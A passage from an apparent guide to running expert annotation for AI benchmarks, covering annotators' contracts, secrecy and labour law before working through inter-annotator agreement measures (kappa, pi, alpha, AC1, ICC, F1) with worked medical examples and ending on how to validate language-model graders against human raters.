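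A contract should name any monitoring software and state what it records, who can see the results and when the company will delete them. Monitoring should stop when paid work stops, and the data should never go to advertisers. For a group of 20 doctors, the organisers could check each name against the medical register and hold one video call instead of repeatedly scanning the doctors' faces.

### European and international rules on platform work

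The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers employment classification and automated management. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) places it among the laws that have made the EU a leader in digital rights for platform workers.

If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. It also restricts the personal data that automated systems may process. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can obtain written reasons and request a review, even if they are genuinely self-employed. Someone in the Indian worker's position could therefore demand an explanation in the EU.

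The directive applies to platforms that organise work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. It would probably not cover a laboratory that hires a few doctors by email and uses no automated system to manage them. Its effect will depend on how each country writes it into national law and enforces it.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, scheduled the final negotiation of a convention on platform work for its June 2026 conference. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Most annotators will still get more immediate protection from their contracts.

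### Secrecy and unknown clients

Annotators often do not know whom they are working for. Outlier gives projects code names such as Jellyfish Rubrics, and one language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that workers are strictly forbidden to discuss who the clients might be. Workers must also sign non-disclosure agreements, and some do not have a copy of what they signed. Okinyi and Oyange (2026) used the GDPR to investigate the treatment of content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, and obtained employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that companies had never given to the workers.

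Evaluation projects have better reasons for secrecy than most labelling projects. If test questions leak, developers may train a model on them, and its score will exaggerate its ability. Graders also judge more fairly if they do not know which model wrote an answer. But neither reason justifies hiding the client's identity or stopping annotators from comparing their pay.

The confidentiality term should cover the questions, answers and reference labels, and end when the organisers publish them. It should expressly allow annotators to discuss pay and working conditions, take legal advice, report wrongdoing and list the work on a CV. The permission to discuss pay is particularly important for contractors in the United States, because federal law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay with colleagues but does not protect contractors.

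The contract should also name the client and state whether it may use the labels for evaluation, training or both. If the client has a genuine reason to remain anonymous, experts should at least learn what kind of organisation it is and what uses it has ruled out. Any new use should require the experts' permission. A doctor might agree to help test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but refuse to help an insurer build a system for rejecting claims.

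### Paying experts to automate their own professions

Even specialists with excellent contracts may be helping to make their profession less valuable. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The specialists' younger colleagues may lose even more, without receiving a fee.

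People usually reply that experts understand this and choose the work because it is flexible and well paid. Flexibility does matter. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher, told AlgorithmWatch about a woman who listed the difficulties of platform work but still said it made her feel free. Experts may also reason that automation will happen without them, so they might as well earn something from it and help make the systems safer.

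This argument is more convincing for people who have other options. A radiologist cited by EconoTimes earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Someone with that radiologist's options can easily turn the work down. A language specialist on Outlier, by contrast, described the job to AlgorithmWatch as a desperate way to get money while unemployed. Free choice also doesn't resolve the concern about colleagues. Each radiologist may be better off accepting the fee, whatever the others do, even if all radiologists would be better off if everyone refused. An individual contract can't solve that problem, but a professional body or union could negotiate common terms.

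The objection is stronger for training than for evaluation. Training on a specialist's labels can directly improve a model's ability to do her work, while a test measures what the model can already do. A benchmark that reveals dangerous advice about ibuprofen may give hospitals a reason to keep doctors involved. But tests can also speed up automation, because developers can use the results to find weaknesses to fix, and employers can use them to identify tasks they could hand over to models. GDPval, for example, compares models' work with that of professionals.

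An expert who is willing to test models but not to train them needs a contract that forbids training on her labels, including by any company that later acquires the data. Organisers of a private benchmark can promise this and enforce it through their agreements with clients. Organisers of a public benchmark can put the same condition in its licence, but they may never find out who has trained on the labels once anyone can download them.

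## Calculating agreement on categories

Once two annotators have labelled the same items separately, the organisers can calculate how closely their labels match. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a comparison of 43 measures of agreement for unordered categories alone. Only a few are in common use, but these can give noticeably different figures for the same labels.

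Suppose the family doctor and the kidney specialist each read 100 chatbot answers and mark every one "acceptable" or "unacceptable":

| | Specialist: acceptable | Specialist: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor: acceptable | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Family doctor: unacceptable | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The family doctor is more lenient. The specialist rejected 20 answers that the family doctor accepted, and accepted none that the family doctor rejected.

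### Percentage agreement

The doctors gave the same label to 80 of the 100 answers, 60 acceptable and 20 unacceptable, so their percentage agreement is 0.80.

This figure is easy to understand but hard to compare between projects. Artstein and Poesio explain that two people picking labels at random, with every label equally likely, would agree on half the items if there were two labels and on a third if there were three. An agreement of 0.80 is therefore a weaker result for a yes-or-no question than for a choice among ten diagnoses. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others.

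Chance-corrected coefficients are meant to remove this effect. Most of them use the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for agreement below that level. Observed agreement is 0.80 whichever coefficient the organisers choose, so the results can differ only through expected agreement, which depends on the definition of chance.

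The coefficient S, which dates from 1954, makes the simplest assumption about chance, that every label is equally likely. With two labels the expected agreement is 0.50, so S is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. Its weakness is that adding an unused label changes the result. If the organisers had offered a third label, "cannot tell", and neither doctor had used it, the expected agreement would have fallen to one third and S would have risen to 0.70, even with every label in the table unchanged. The other coefficients use the annotators' actual labels to estimate how often each label would turn up by chance.

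### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, uses each annotator's own rate of choosing each label. The family doctor accepts 80% of answers and the specialist accepts 60%. The calculation uses these rates to estimate how often the two would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own rates.

1. Both would say "acceptable" for 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 of the answers.
2. Both would say "unacceptable" for 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.
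3. Expected agreement is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56.
4. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.24 ÷ 0.44 = 0.545.

### Scott's pi

Scott's pi is five years older and uses a single set of rates for all annotators. The two doctors gave 200 labels between them, of which 80 + 60 = 140 were "acceptable". The pooled rates are therefore 70% acceptable and 30% unacceptable.

1. Two labels drawn at these rates would both be "acceptable" with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.
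2. Both would be "unacceptable" with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.
3. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.
4. Pi is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 = 0.524.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For unordered (nominal) categories, alpha counts any two different labels as a full disagreement. Other versions of alpha count labels that are close together on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement. Like pi, alpha pools the labels, but it treats them as a finite set, as if all 200 were written on slips of paper and two slips were drawn without putting the first one back.

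1. Observed disagreement is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20.
2. The two slips would differ with probability 2 × (140 ÷ 200) × (60 ÷ 199) = 0.4221.
3. Alpha is 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.4221) = 0.526.

Putting the first slip back would make the probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42, and the result would be Scott's pi.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shortcut for two annotators and two possible labels. Alpha equals 1 − (d × (n − 1)) ÷ (a × b), where d is the number of disputed items, n is the total number of labels assigned, and a and b are the number of times each label was used. In this example, that is 1 − (20 × 199) ÷ (140 × 60), which is again 0.526.

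### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, instead assumes that an annotator either knows the right label or picks one at random. Under this assumption, agreement is due to chance only if at least one annotator was guessing, so the calculation needs an estimate of how often that happened.

Nobody can observe the guesses directly, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are split, reasoning that random guessing would produce an even split. The estimate is 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of "acceptable" labels. It equals 1 if the labels are split evenly and 0 if every item gets the same label.

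1. The estimated share of answers on which at least one doctor guessed is 4 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.84.
2. A guess between two labels matches the other doctor's label half the time, so expected agreement is 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42.
3. AC1 is (0.80 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 0.38 ÷ 0.58 = 0.655.

The same 100 answers have now produced five coefficients:

| Coefficient | What "chance" means | Expected agreement | Result |
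|---|---|---|---|
| S | Every label is equally likely | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator labels at their own rates | 0.560 | 0.545 |
| Scott's pi | Everyone labels at the pooled rates | 0.580 | 0.524 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels come from the pooled set, without replacement | 0.578 | 0.526 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Annotators guess on some items only | 0.420 | 0.655 |

### Why kappa is higher than pi

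Kappa is higher than pi here because the same doctor was more lenient in all 20 disagreements. If each doctor had been more lenient in ten of them, both would have accepted 70 answers. Percentage agreement would still be 0.80 and pi would still be 0.524, but kappa would fall from 0.545 to 0.524.

Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious fault. A consistent difference between annotators is evidence that the labelling is unreliable, they argue, and it should not raise the coefficient. They conclude that kappa is unsuitable for measuring the reliability of data at all. (Krippendorff was recommending his own coefficient instead, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

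Artstein and Poesio think the behaviour has a reasonable explanation. They imagine an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two will often disagree, but when both say "buy", the investor has more reason for confidence than if two like-minded analysts had said it. Similarly, an answer that even the lenient family doctor rejected is probably bad. On this view, kappa indicates how far to trust the labels on which these two particular people agreed.

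The organisers of a benchmark project usually want to know whether one person can safely label each remaining item. If the family doctor and the specialist divided those items between them, an answer's label would depend partly on which of them labelled it, since one accepts 80% of answers and the other 60%. The coefficient should fully penalise that difference, so Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for measuring reliability.

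Pi measures agreement between arbitrary annotators following the instructions, while kappa measures agreement between the particular people who did the work. Organisers should choose based on which of these they want to know. Some researchers have recommended kappa whenever annotators use the labels at different rates, because they believe pi works only if the rates are similar, which Artstein and Poesio call a misconception.

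The choice between kappa and pi usually has little effect on the measured agreement. Artstein and Poesio needed "a lot of experimentation" to construct an example in which the two fell on opposite sides of 0.80, a popular threshold, and the values were 0.801 and 0.7995. The gap shrinks as the number of annotators grows. In their experiment with 18 people, alpha and a version of it that used individual rates never differed beyond the third decimal place.

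### Why AC1 is higher still

With two labels, the expected agreement for AC1 is always 1 minus the expected agreement for pi, so the table has 0.42 for AC1 and 0.58 for pi. If the labels were split evenly, both figures would be 0.50 and the coefficients would be equal. As one label becomes more common, expected agreement rises towards 1 for pi and falls towards 0 for AC1. The two coefficients can therefore differ widely on a dataset where nearly every answer is acceptable, which is the situation Gwet designed AC1 to handle.

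Gwet tested AC1 on simulated data in which 95% of cases belonged to one category. AC1 came within about 2% of the true reliability on average, while kappa and pi were between 32% and 63% too low. However, the simulated raters followed the assumptions of Gwet's theory exactly, either knowing the right label or picking one at random. The simulation shows that AC1 works well for such raters, but it doesn't show that doctors rate cases this way.

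The two doctors in the example don't seem to have been guessing. In all 20 of their disagreements, the family doctor accepted an answer that the specialist rejected. If either had been guessing, some of the disagreements should have gone the other way. A simpler explanation is that both were sure of their judgments and the specialist applied a stricter standard, a possibility that Gwet's account leaves out.

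The estimate of how often the doctors guessed also fits these labels badly. If at least one doctor had guessed on 84 of the 100 answers and half of those had matched by luck, the doctors would have agreed on only 16 + 42 = 58 answers, but they agreed on 80. Gwet presents the estimate as an approximation that works best when one category is very common or very rare, which is not the case with the 70–30 split here.

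AC1 also shares S's weakness that adding an unused label can raise the score. For *q* labels, its expected agreement is the sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over the labels, divided by *q* − 1. Adding the unused label "cannot tell" would halve expected agreement to 0.21 and raise AC1 from 0.655 to 0.747, while kappa, pi and alpha would not change. Anyone who reports AC1 should therefore state how many labels the calculation included.

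### Fleiss' kappa and Scott's pi

With three or more annotators, some may agree on an item while others don't. In 1971, Fleiss proposed measuring agreement on each item as the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three doctors accept an answer and one rejects it, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that answer is one third. Observed agreement is the average of this share over all the items. Expected agreement is calculated from the pooled rates, as in Scott's pi.

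Fleiss called the result kappa, and the name has caused confusion ever since. James describes it as a generalisation of Cohen's kappa to several annotators, but adds that it is equivalent to Scott's pi when every item has the same number of labels. Artstein and Poesio, Hayes and Krippendorff, and Gwet all say that Fleiss generalised Scott's pi. The 100 answers confirm this, since with only two doctors Fleiss' formula gives 0.524, the value of Scott's pi, rather than 0.545, the value of Cohen's kappa.

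Cohen's kappa has extensions to several annotators. Davies and Fleiss's 1982 extension uses each annotator's individual rates, while Conger's kappa combines the results for every pair of annotators. *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019), a package for the statistical language R, offers Cohen's, Conger's and Fleiss' kappas as separate options, so users have to know which one they want. Readers of older papers may not be able to tell which kappa was used. Artstein and Poesio found that in computational linguistics "kappa" usually meant Fleiss' coefficient, although the name came from Cohen's.

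### Alpha is close to pi, not equal to kappa

James also states that, for two annotators with unordered categories and no missing labels, alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa. The example meets those conditions, but alpha is 0.526 and kappa is 0.545. Hayes and Krippendorff describe alpha in this case as "asymptotically equal" to Scott's pi, meaning the two converge as the number of items grows.

The exact relationship follows from the correction for sample size that Artstein and Poesio describe. If *n* is the total number of labels and none is missing,

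alpha = pi + (1 − pi) ÷ *n*

For the two doctors, that is 0.524 + 0.476 ÷ 200 = 0.526. The mistake is understandable because kappa and pi are equal when both annotators use the labels at the same rates, and alpha is then close to both.

A very small sample can also make the mistake look right. Krippendorff works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items and agree on six. Meg gives the more common label to eight items and Owen gives it to six. Alpha is 0.095. For the same labels, kappa is 0.091 and pi is 0.048, so alpha is much nearer to kappa, but only because the sample is so small. If the pair judged 100 items with the same pattern of answers, kappa and pi would not change and alpha would drop to 0.052.

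### Missing labels

In a real project, doctors fall ill, skip items or label different batches. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, in their standard forms, cannot use an item that lacks a label. Alpha can, as long as at least two people labelled the item. Suppose three doctors judge six answers and leave four of the 18 possible labels blank:

| Answer | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Labels used | Share of pairs that disagree |
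|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | unacceptable | unacceptable | – | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | acceptable | – | unacceptable | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | – | unacceptable | – | 0 | – |

Only one doctor judged answer 6, so that label has nothing to pair with and drops out completely. The other five answers have 13 labels, six "acceptable" and seven "unacceptable". Alpha then takes three steps:

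1. Weight each answer's disagreement by its number of labels and divide by the total. Answer 2 contributes 3 × 2/3 = 2 and answer 4 contributes 2 × 1 = 2, so observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 13 = 0.308.
2. Find the probability that two of the 13 labels, drawn without replacement, would differ. This is 2 × 6 × 7 ÷ (13 × 12) = 0.538.
3. Alpha is 1 − (0.308 ÷ 0.538) = 0.429.

To use Fleiss' kappa, the organisers would have to discard every answer with a blank, which leaves answers 1, 2 and 5. The average agreement between pairs on these is (1 + 1/3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.778. Five of the nine labels are "acceptable", so expected agreement is (5/9)² + (4/9)² = 0.506, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.55. Alpha for the same three answers is 0.60. Both figures are higher than 0.429 mainly because they leave out answer 4, on which the doctors disagreed.

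Six answers are far too few to draw any conclusion about the doctors, but the method is the same for any number of answers. In Krippendorff's example, four observers judge 12 items using five categories, and seven of the 48 labels are missing. One item has only one label, which is excluded, and the remaining 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743.

Adding annotators doesn't in itself lower alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that alpha is calculated from pairs of labels, so its value doesn't depend on the number of annotators. A third annotator lowers it only if they disagree with the first two more than the first two disagree with each other.

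Alpha also can't account for why a label is missing. If doctors skip the answers they find difficult, the remaining labels will be mostly for easy cases, and alpha will overstate how well the doctors would agree on the whole set. Organisers can check for this by asking for a reason whenever someone leaves an item blank. If most of the reasons amount to "I wasn't sure", alpha measures agreement only on the answers doctors felt confident about.

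### Marked passages of text

Sometimes annotators mark passages, or spans, within a text. The organisers might ask both doctors to highlight every piece of dangerous advice in a long chatbot answer. The doctors then have to decide whether each passage is dangerous and where it begins and ends.

The usual measure is pairwise F1, which James describes as treating one annotator's spans as the correct set and scoring the other's against it. Suppose the family doctor highlights eight passages, the specialist highlights ten, and six of them match exactly. If the specialist's set counts as correct, then 6 of the family doctor's 8 passages are right (a precision of 0.75) and the family doctor found 6 of the specialist's 10 (a recall of 0.60). F1 combines the two:

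F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (first annotator's spans + second annotator's spans) = 12 ÷ 18 = 0.667

Treating the family doctor's set as correct would swap precision and recall but leave F1 unchanged, so the organisers can choose either set. With more than two annotators, they can average F1 over all pairs.

F1 depends heavily on what counts as a match. If the family doctor highlights "two or three days of ibuprofen would be fine" and the specialist highlights only "ibuprofen would be fine", they have found the same problem, but exact matching counts these as two unmatched passages. If two more pairs of passages overlapped in this way and the organisers accepted any overlap, there would be eight matches and F1 would rise to 0.889. Reporting F1 under both rules shows how much of the disagreement is only about where passages start and end.

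F1 does not correct for chance agreement, and a correction is hard to add. Kappa requires the number of items that both annotators left unmarked, but it is unclear what counts as an item. A text of 100 words contains 5,050 possible passages, counting every start and end point. If each of these is an item, kappa for the two doctors is 0.666, almost identical to F1, because they are so unlikely to mark the same passage by chance. If the doctors were instead choosing from 40 whole sentences, the same counts would give a kappa of 0.571.

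Neither calculation describes random highlighting very well. Real passages vary in length, and annotators seldom mark two overlapping passages, so the 5,050 possibilities are not independent decisions. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (Li, Rose and colleagues, 2024) calls chance correction clearly desirable for such tasks but notes that no method has been widely adopted and that estimating chance agreement is still an open problem.

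Krippendorff proposed a version of alpha for comparing marked passages, in which the disagreement between two overlapping passages is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts that don't overlap. If one doctor starts three words earlier and the other finishes two words later, the disagreement is 3² + 2² = 13. Artstein and Poesio caution that this version doesn't allow one person's passages to overlap each other, so it can't be used for some tasks. A later measure, gamma, finds the best way to pair up the annotators' passages and then corrects for chance, but James considers it conceptually complex and slow to compute.

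A project can often avoid the problem by dividing each answer into sentences and asking the doctors to label each one "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The organisers lose the exact boundaries of the dangerous passages, but they can use alpha.

### Choosing a measure

For most labels, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", nominal alpha is the most practical choice. It suits the usual aim of testing whether other annotators would produce the same labels, and the organisers can keep using it if a third doctor joins or somebody misses a batch. Percentage agreement is worth calculating alongside any of the coefficients below.

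| Type of label | Annotators | Missing labels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | Two | None | Alpha or Scott's pi; Cohen's kappa if only these two annotators matter |
| Unordered categories | Three or more | None | Alpha or Fleiss' kappa |
| Unordered categories | Two or more | Some | Alpha |
| Unordered categories, with one far more common than the rest | Two or more | None or some | Alpha, with AC1 beside it |
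| Ordered ratings or numerical scores | Two or more | None or some | A version of alpha that counts near misses as smaller disagreements |
| Marked passages | Two | None | Pairwise F1, for exact and overlapping matches |
| Marked passages | Three or more | None or some | Average pairwise F1 for annotators who marked the same texts; gamma if chance correction is essential |

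## Agreement on ratings and preferences, and between people and model graders

Nominal alpha counts any two different labels as a full disagreement, but on a rating scale, two annotators who give a 4 and a 5 nearly agree. Ratings therefore require measures that account for the size of a disagreement.

### Scores on a scale

Suppose the two doctors score 100 chatbot answers for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The kidney specialist gives a 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 answers each. The family doctor gives every answer exactly one point more. They never choose the same score, yet their scores correlate perfectly, because correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Other measures give very different results for the same scores:

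| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.69 |
| Interval alpha | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.33 |
| Nominal alpha | −0.27 |

**Weighted kappa** extends Cohen's kappa by giving larger disagreements more weight:

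weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ expected weighted disagreement)

Linear weights use the gap between two scores, and quadratic weights use its square. Every gap here is one point, so the observed disagreement is 1 with either. Randomly pairing one doctor's scores with the other's would give an average squared gap of 3.5, so kappa with quadratic weights is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71. The average unsquared gap would be 1.5, so kappa with linear weights is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. Anyone who reports weighted kappa therefore needs to state the weights.

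**Interval alpha** also squares the gaps, but it calculates the expected disagreement by pooling all 200 scores and drawing pairs from them. The average squared gap between these pairs is 3.015, which makes alpha 0.67. As with unordered categories, kappa is higher because it penalises a consistent difference between two annotators less than alpha does.

Interval alpha assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. **Ordinal alpha** relies only on the order of the scores. It measures the distance between two scores by counting the project's ratings that lie between them, plus half of the ratings at each of the two scores. If the doctors rarely gave a 1 or a 2, ordinal alpha would treat a disagreement between those scores as small. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, assuming equal spacing is usually defensible for scales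 with at least five roughly even steps.

The **intraclass correlation coefficient** (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. In the example, differences between the answers contribute a variance of 1.26, differences in the doctors' leniency contribute 0.50, and there is no random error. The absolute-agreement version counts leniency as error, so it is 1.26 ÷ (1.26 + 0.50), or 0.72. The consistency version ignores leniency and is 1.00. Researchers often write these two versions as ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1). They use a third version, ICC(1,1), when each item has a different random set of raters. Quadratic weighted kappa estimates the intraclass correlation, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, which is why the kappa of 0.71 is so close to the ICC of 0.72.

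Papers sometimes report Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's. It matches the consistency version of the ICC for an average of several raters, although James describes it as equivalent to the one-way ICC, the version for random sets of raters. For the two doctors, Cronbach's alpha is 1.00, while the one-way ICC for their average is 0.80. Readers who took Cronbach's alpha for a measure of absolute agreement would miss the one-point difference.

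Whether that difference matters depends on which models each doctor scores. If both doctors score every model's answers, the family doctor's leniency raises all the models' scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the specialist scores one model and the family doctor scores another, the second model gains a point only because its rater is more lenient. Unless every rater scores every model, organisers should use a measure that counts leniency as disagreement. Interval and ordinal alpha both do this, and both can be calculated when some scores are missing.

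### The reliability of an average

Many projects collect several ratings per item and publish only the mean. The mean is more reliable than a single rating because random errors partly cancel. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, then *r* is the share of variance that comes from the items and 1 − *r* is the share that comes from error. Averaging *k* ratings with independent errors leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the mean is therefore *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

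reliability of the mean = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Ratings per item | Reliability of the mean when *r* = 0.45 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.90 |

The first two extra raters add 0.26, but going from five raters to 11 adds only 0.10.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people rated how similar 353 pairs of words were. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the mean of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. They then had new crowdworkers repeat the full set of ratings twice. The two sets of 13-person means agreed at 0.94, and the formula predicted the results closely from only two ratings per pair.

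The formula applies to means of numerical ratings from interchangeable raters whose errors are independent. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the raters share. The formula also doesn't apply to majority votes on labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", for which Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent. A project that publishes majority votes can instead have two separate panels label the same items and calculate the agreement between the two sets of votes.

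If the average of five doctors' scores has a reliability of 0.80, each doctor's own scores have a reliability of 0.45. If the organisers collect five ratings for a sample and then have one doctor score the rest, most of their dataset has a reliability of 0.45. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both numbers, since the single-rating reliability describes the labelling process and the reliability of the average describes the published means. High reliability for the means can also hide vague instructions, which a project could have fixed for less money than it spent on hiring more raters.

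### Choices between two outputs

When annotators choose the better of two outputs, organisers have to decide how to count ties. Suppose two doctors compare 100 pairs of answers. They pick the same winner in 60 pairs, both call a tie in 10, pick opposite winners in 10, and in the other 20 one doctor picks a winner while the other calls a tie. If each doctor chose the two sides equally often, there are three reasonable ways to calculate agreement:

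| Treatment of ties | Percentage agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| A third category, like any other | 70% | 0.53 |
| A midpoint between the two answers | 80%, with half credit for a tie against a winner | 0.63 |
| Leave out every pair with a tie | 86% | 0.72 |

Treating a tie as a midpoint usually makes the most sense, because "A is better" is closer to "about equal" than to "B is better". Leaving ties out makes agreement look higher by removing the close comparisons. If organisers forbid ties, doctors who see no difference have to guess, which lowers agreement even though their opinions haven't changed.

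The order of the outputs can also raise agreement. If two doctors both lean towards whichever answer appears first, and both see the pairs in the same order, they will agree more often. Reliability measures can't detect this shared bias because they pick up only errors that vary. Organisers should randomise the order separately for each annotator and record it. They can also show some pairs again with the order reversed, since someone who picks the first answer both times has contradicted themselves. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends the same check for language models. If a model grader decides 80% of pairs on merit and otherwise picks the first answer, reversing the order will expose contradictions in 20% of pairs.

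Even well-run comparisons often produce low agreement. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report a human alpha of 0.28 for preferences between chatbot answers in one dataset, 0.12 for generated images in two others and 0.01 for synthetic speech. Some of this disagreement reflects taste, but an alpha of 0.01 means that one person's choice barely helps predict another's, so a single preference label per pair would be almost useless as a reference.

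### Rubric verdicts

Two people can give an answer the same total score on a rubric for completely different reasons:

| Criterion | Points | Family doctor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | 2 | met | met |
| Warns about ibuprofen with lisinopril | 3 | met | not met |
| Gives the maximum dose of paracetamol | 1 | not met | met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | not met | met |
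| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The doctors agree on the total but disagree on three of the four criteria, including the one about safety. Two people may also agree on nine of a rubric's ten criteria and still give very different totals if the tenth carries half the points.

Organisers should therefore measure agreement on the total, using interval alpha or the ICC, and on each met-or-not-met criterion, using nominal alpha. Agreement on the total matters most if readers will see only average totals. If the project also publishes how often models warn about drug interactions, it needs reliable verdicts on that criterion.

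Calculating one alpha for all the criteria together can be badly misleading. Suppose models meet half of a rubric's criteria 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Two graders who knew these rates but ignored the answers could assign verdicts at random in those proportions and agree on 90.5% of them. Since half of all verdicts would be "met", the agreement expected by chance in the pooled data would be 50%, and alpha would be about 0.81. For each individual criterion, however, alpha would be about zero.

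Agreement can differ widely between qualities even when the same people judge them. On SummEval, the set of rated news summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an ordinal alpha between experts of 0.798 for factual consistency, 0.588 for fluency and 0.398 for relevance. The experts largely agreed about factual errors but much less about which points a summary should include, and an average of the three values would not show this difference.

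### Why common scores can flatter a model grader

Teams with thousands of answers to mark often want a language model to do it, and they need to check the model's judgments against people's. The same measures of agreement apply, but two popular shortcuts can make a model grader look better than it is.

Correlation ignores leniency in models as it does in doctors. In tests of graders for Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models with people on a scale from 1 to 4. Llama 2 70B reached a rank correlation of 0.68, not far behind GPT-4o's 0.73. Yet its alpha was only 0.32, against 0.70 for GPT-4o, and it gave the same score as the human in 26% of cases, about as often as someone picking scores at random. It might still help to rank documents, but a rule such as "accept anything rated 3 or higher" would fail. (Pradhan and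 colleagues themselves prefer a weighted version of AC1, called AC2, when most ratings fall at one end of the scale. It depends on a similar assumption about guessing.)

The other shortcut is to measure accuracy against the majority label. Like percentage agreement, accuracy can be high just because one label is very common. Omar and colleagues point out that there is also no obvious maximum to expect, because individual people disagree with the majority too. A score of 80% might be excellent for judging jokes but poor for checking drug doses.

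Comparing the model with an individual person solves this only if the comparison is fair. Suppose three doctors and a model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and make independent errors. Each doctor matches the majority of the three on 84% of items, because the majority includes their own vote. The model has no vote and matches the majority on only 74%, so it looks worse than the doctors even though it is equally accurate. If organisers instead compare the model with each doctor, and the doctors with each other, one pair at a time, every pair agrees on 68% of items.

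Haldar and Hockenmaier report both kinds of figure for MT-Bench, in which judges compare two chatbots' conversations and may call a tie. They also ran three of the models three times each with identical settings:

| Judge | Accuracy against the human majority | Alpha with people | Alpha with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.7% | 0.478 | not measured |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 0.426 | 0.563 |
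| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 0.396 | not measured |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 66.8% | 0.385 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 0.239 | 0.265 |

Measured by alpha, people agree only moderately, and Qwen3 comes close to them. Accuracy makes people seem to agree well and Qwen3 seem far behind, partly because it doesn't correct for chance and perhaps also because people's own votes count towards the majority.

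### Testing whether a model can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It gives the model an allowance because people cost more, and the recommended allowance is larger for experts than for crowdworkers. This is economically reasonable, but it makes the test easier for a model that grades medical work because doctors are expensive.

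He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, ask whether a model can join a group of annotators without noticeably changing how well the group agrees. Their method has six steps:

1. Have two separate groups of people label the same items, and calculate alpha for each group. Multiply the difference by a chosen fraction, such as one half, to get the largest change that will count as negligible. This is the margin.
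2. Take one of the groups and replace one person's labels with the model's, only on the items that person labelled. Recalculate alpha, restore the person's labels and repeat for everyone else.
3. Draw a random sample of items, allowing the same item to appear more than once, and calculate alpha for the original group and every altered group on that sample. This resampling is called a bootstrap.
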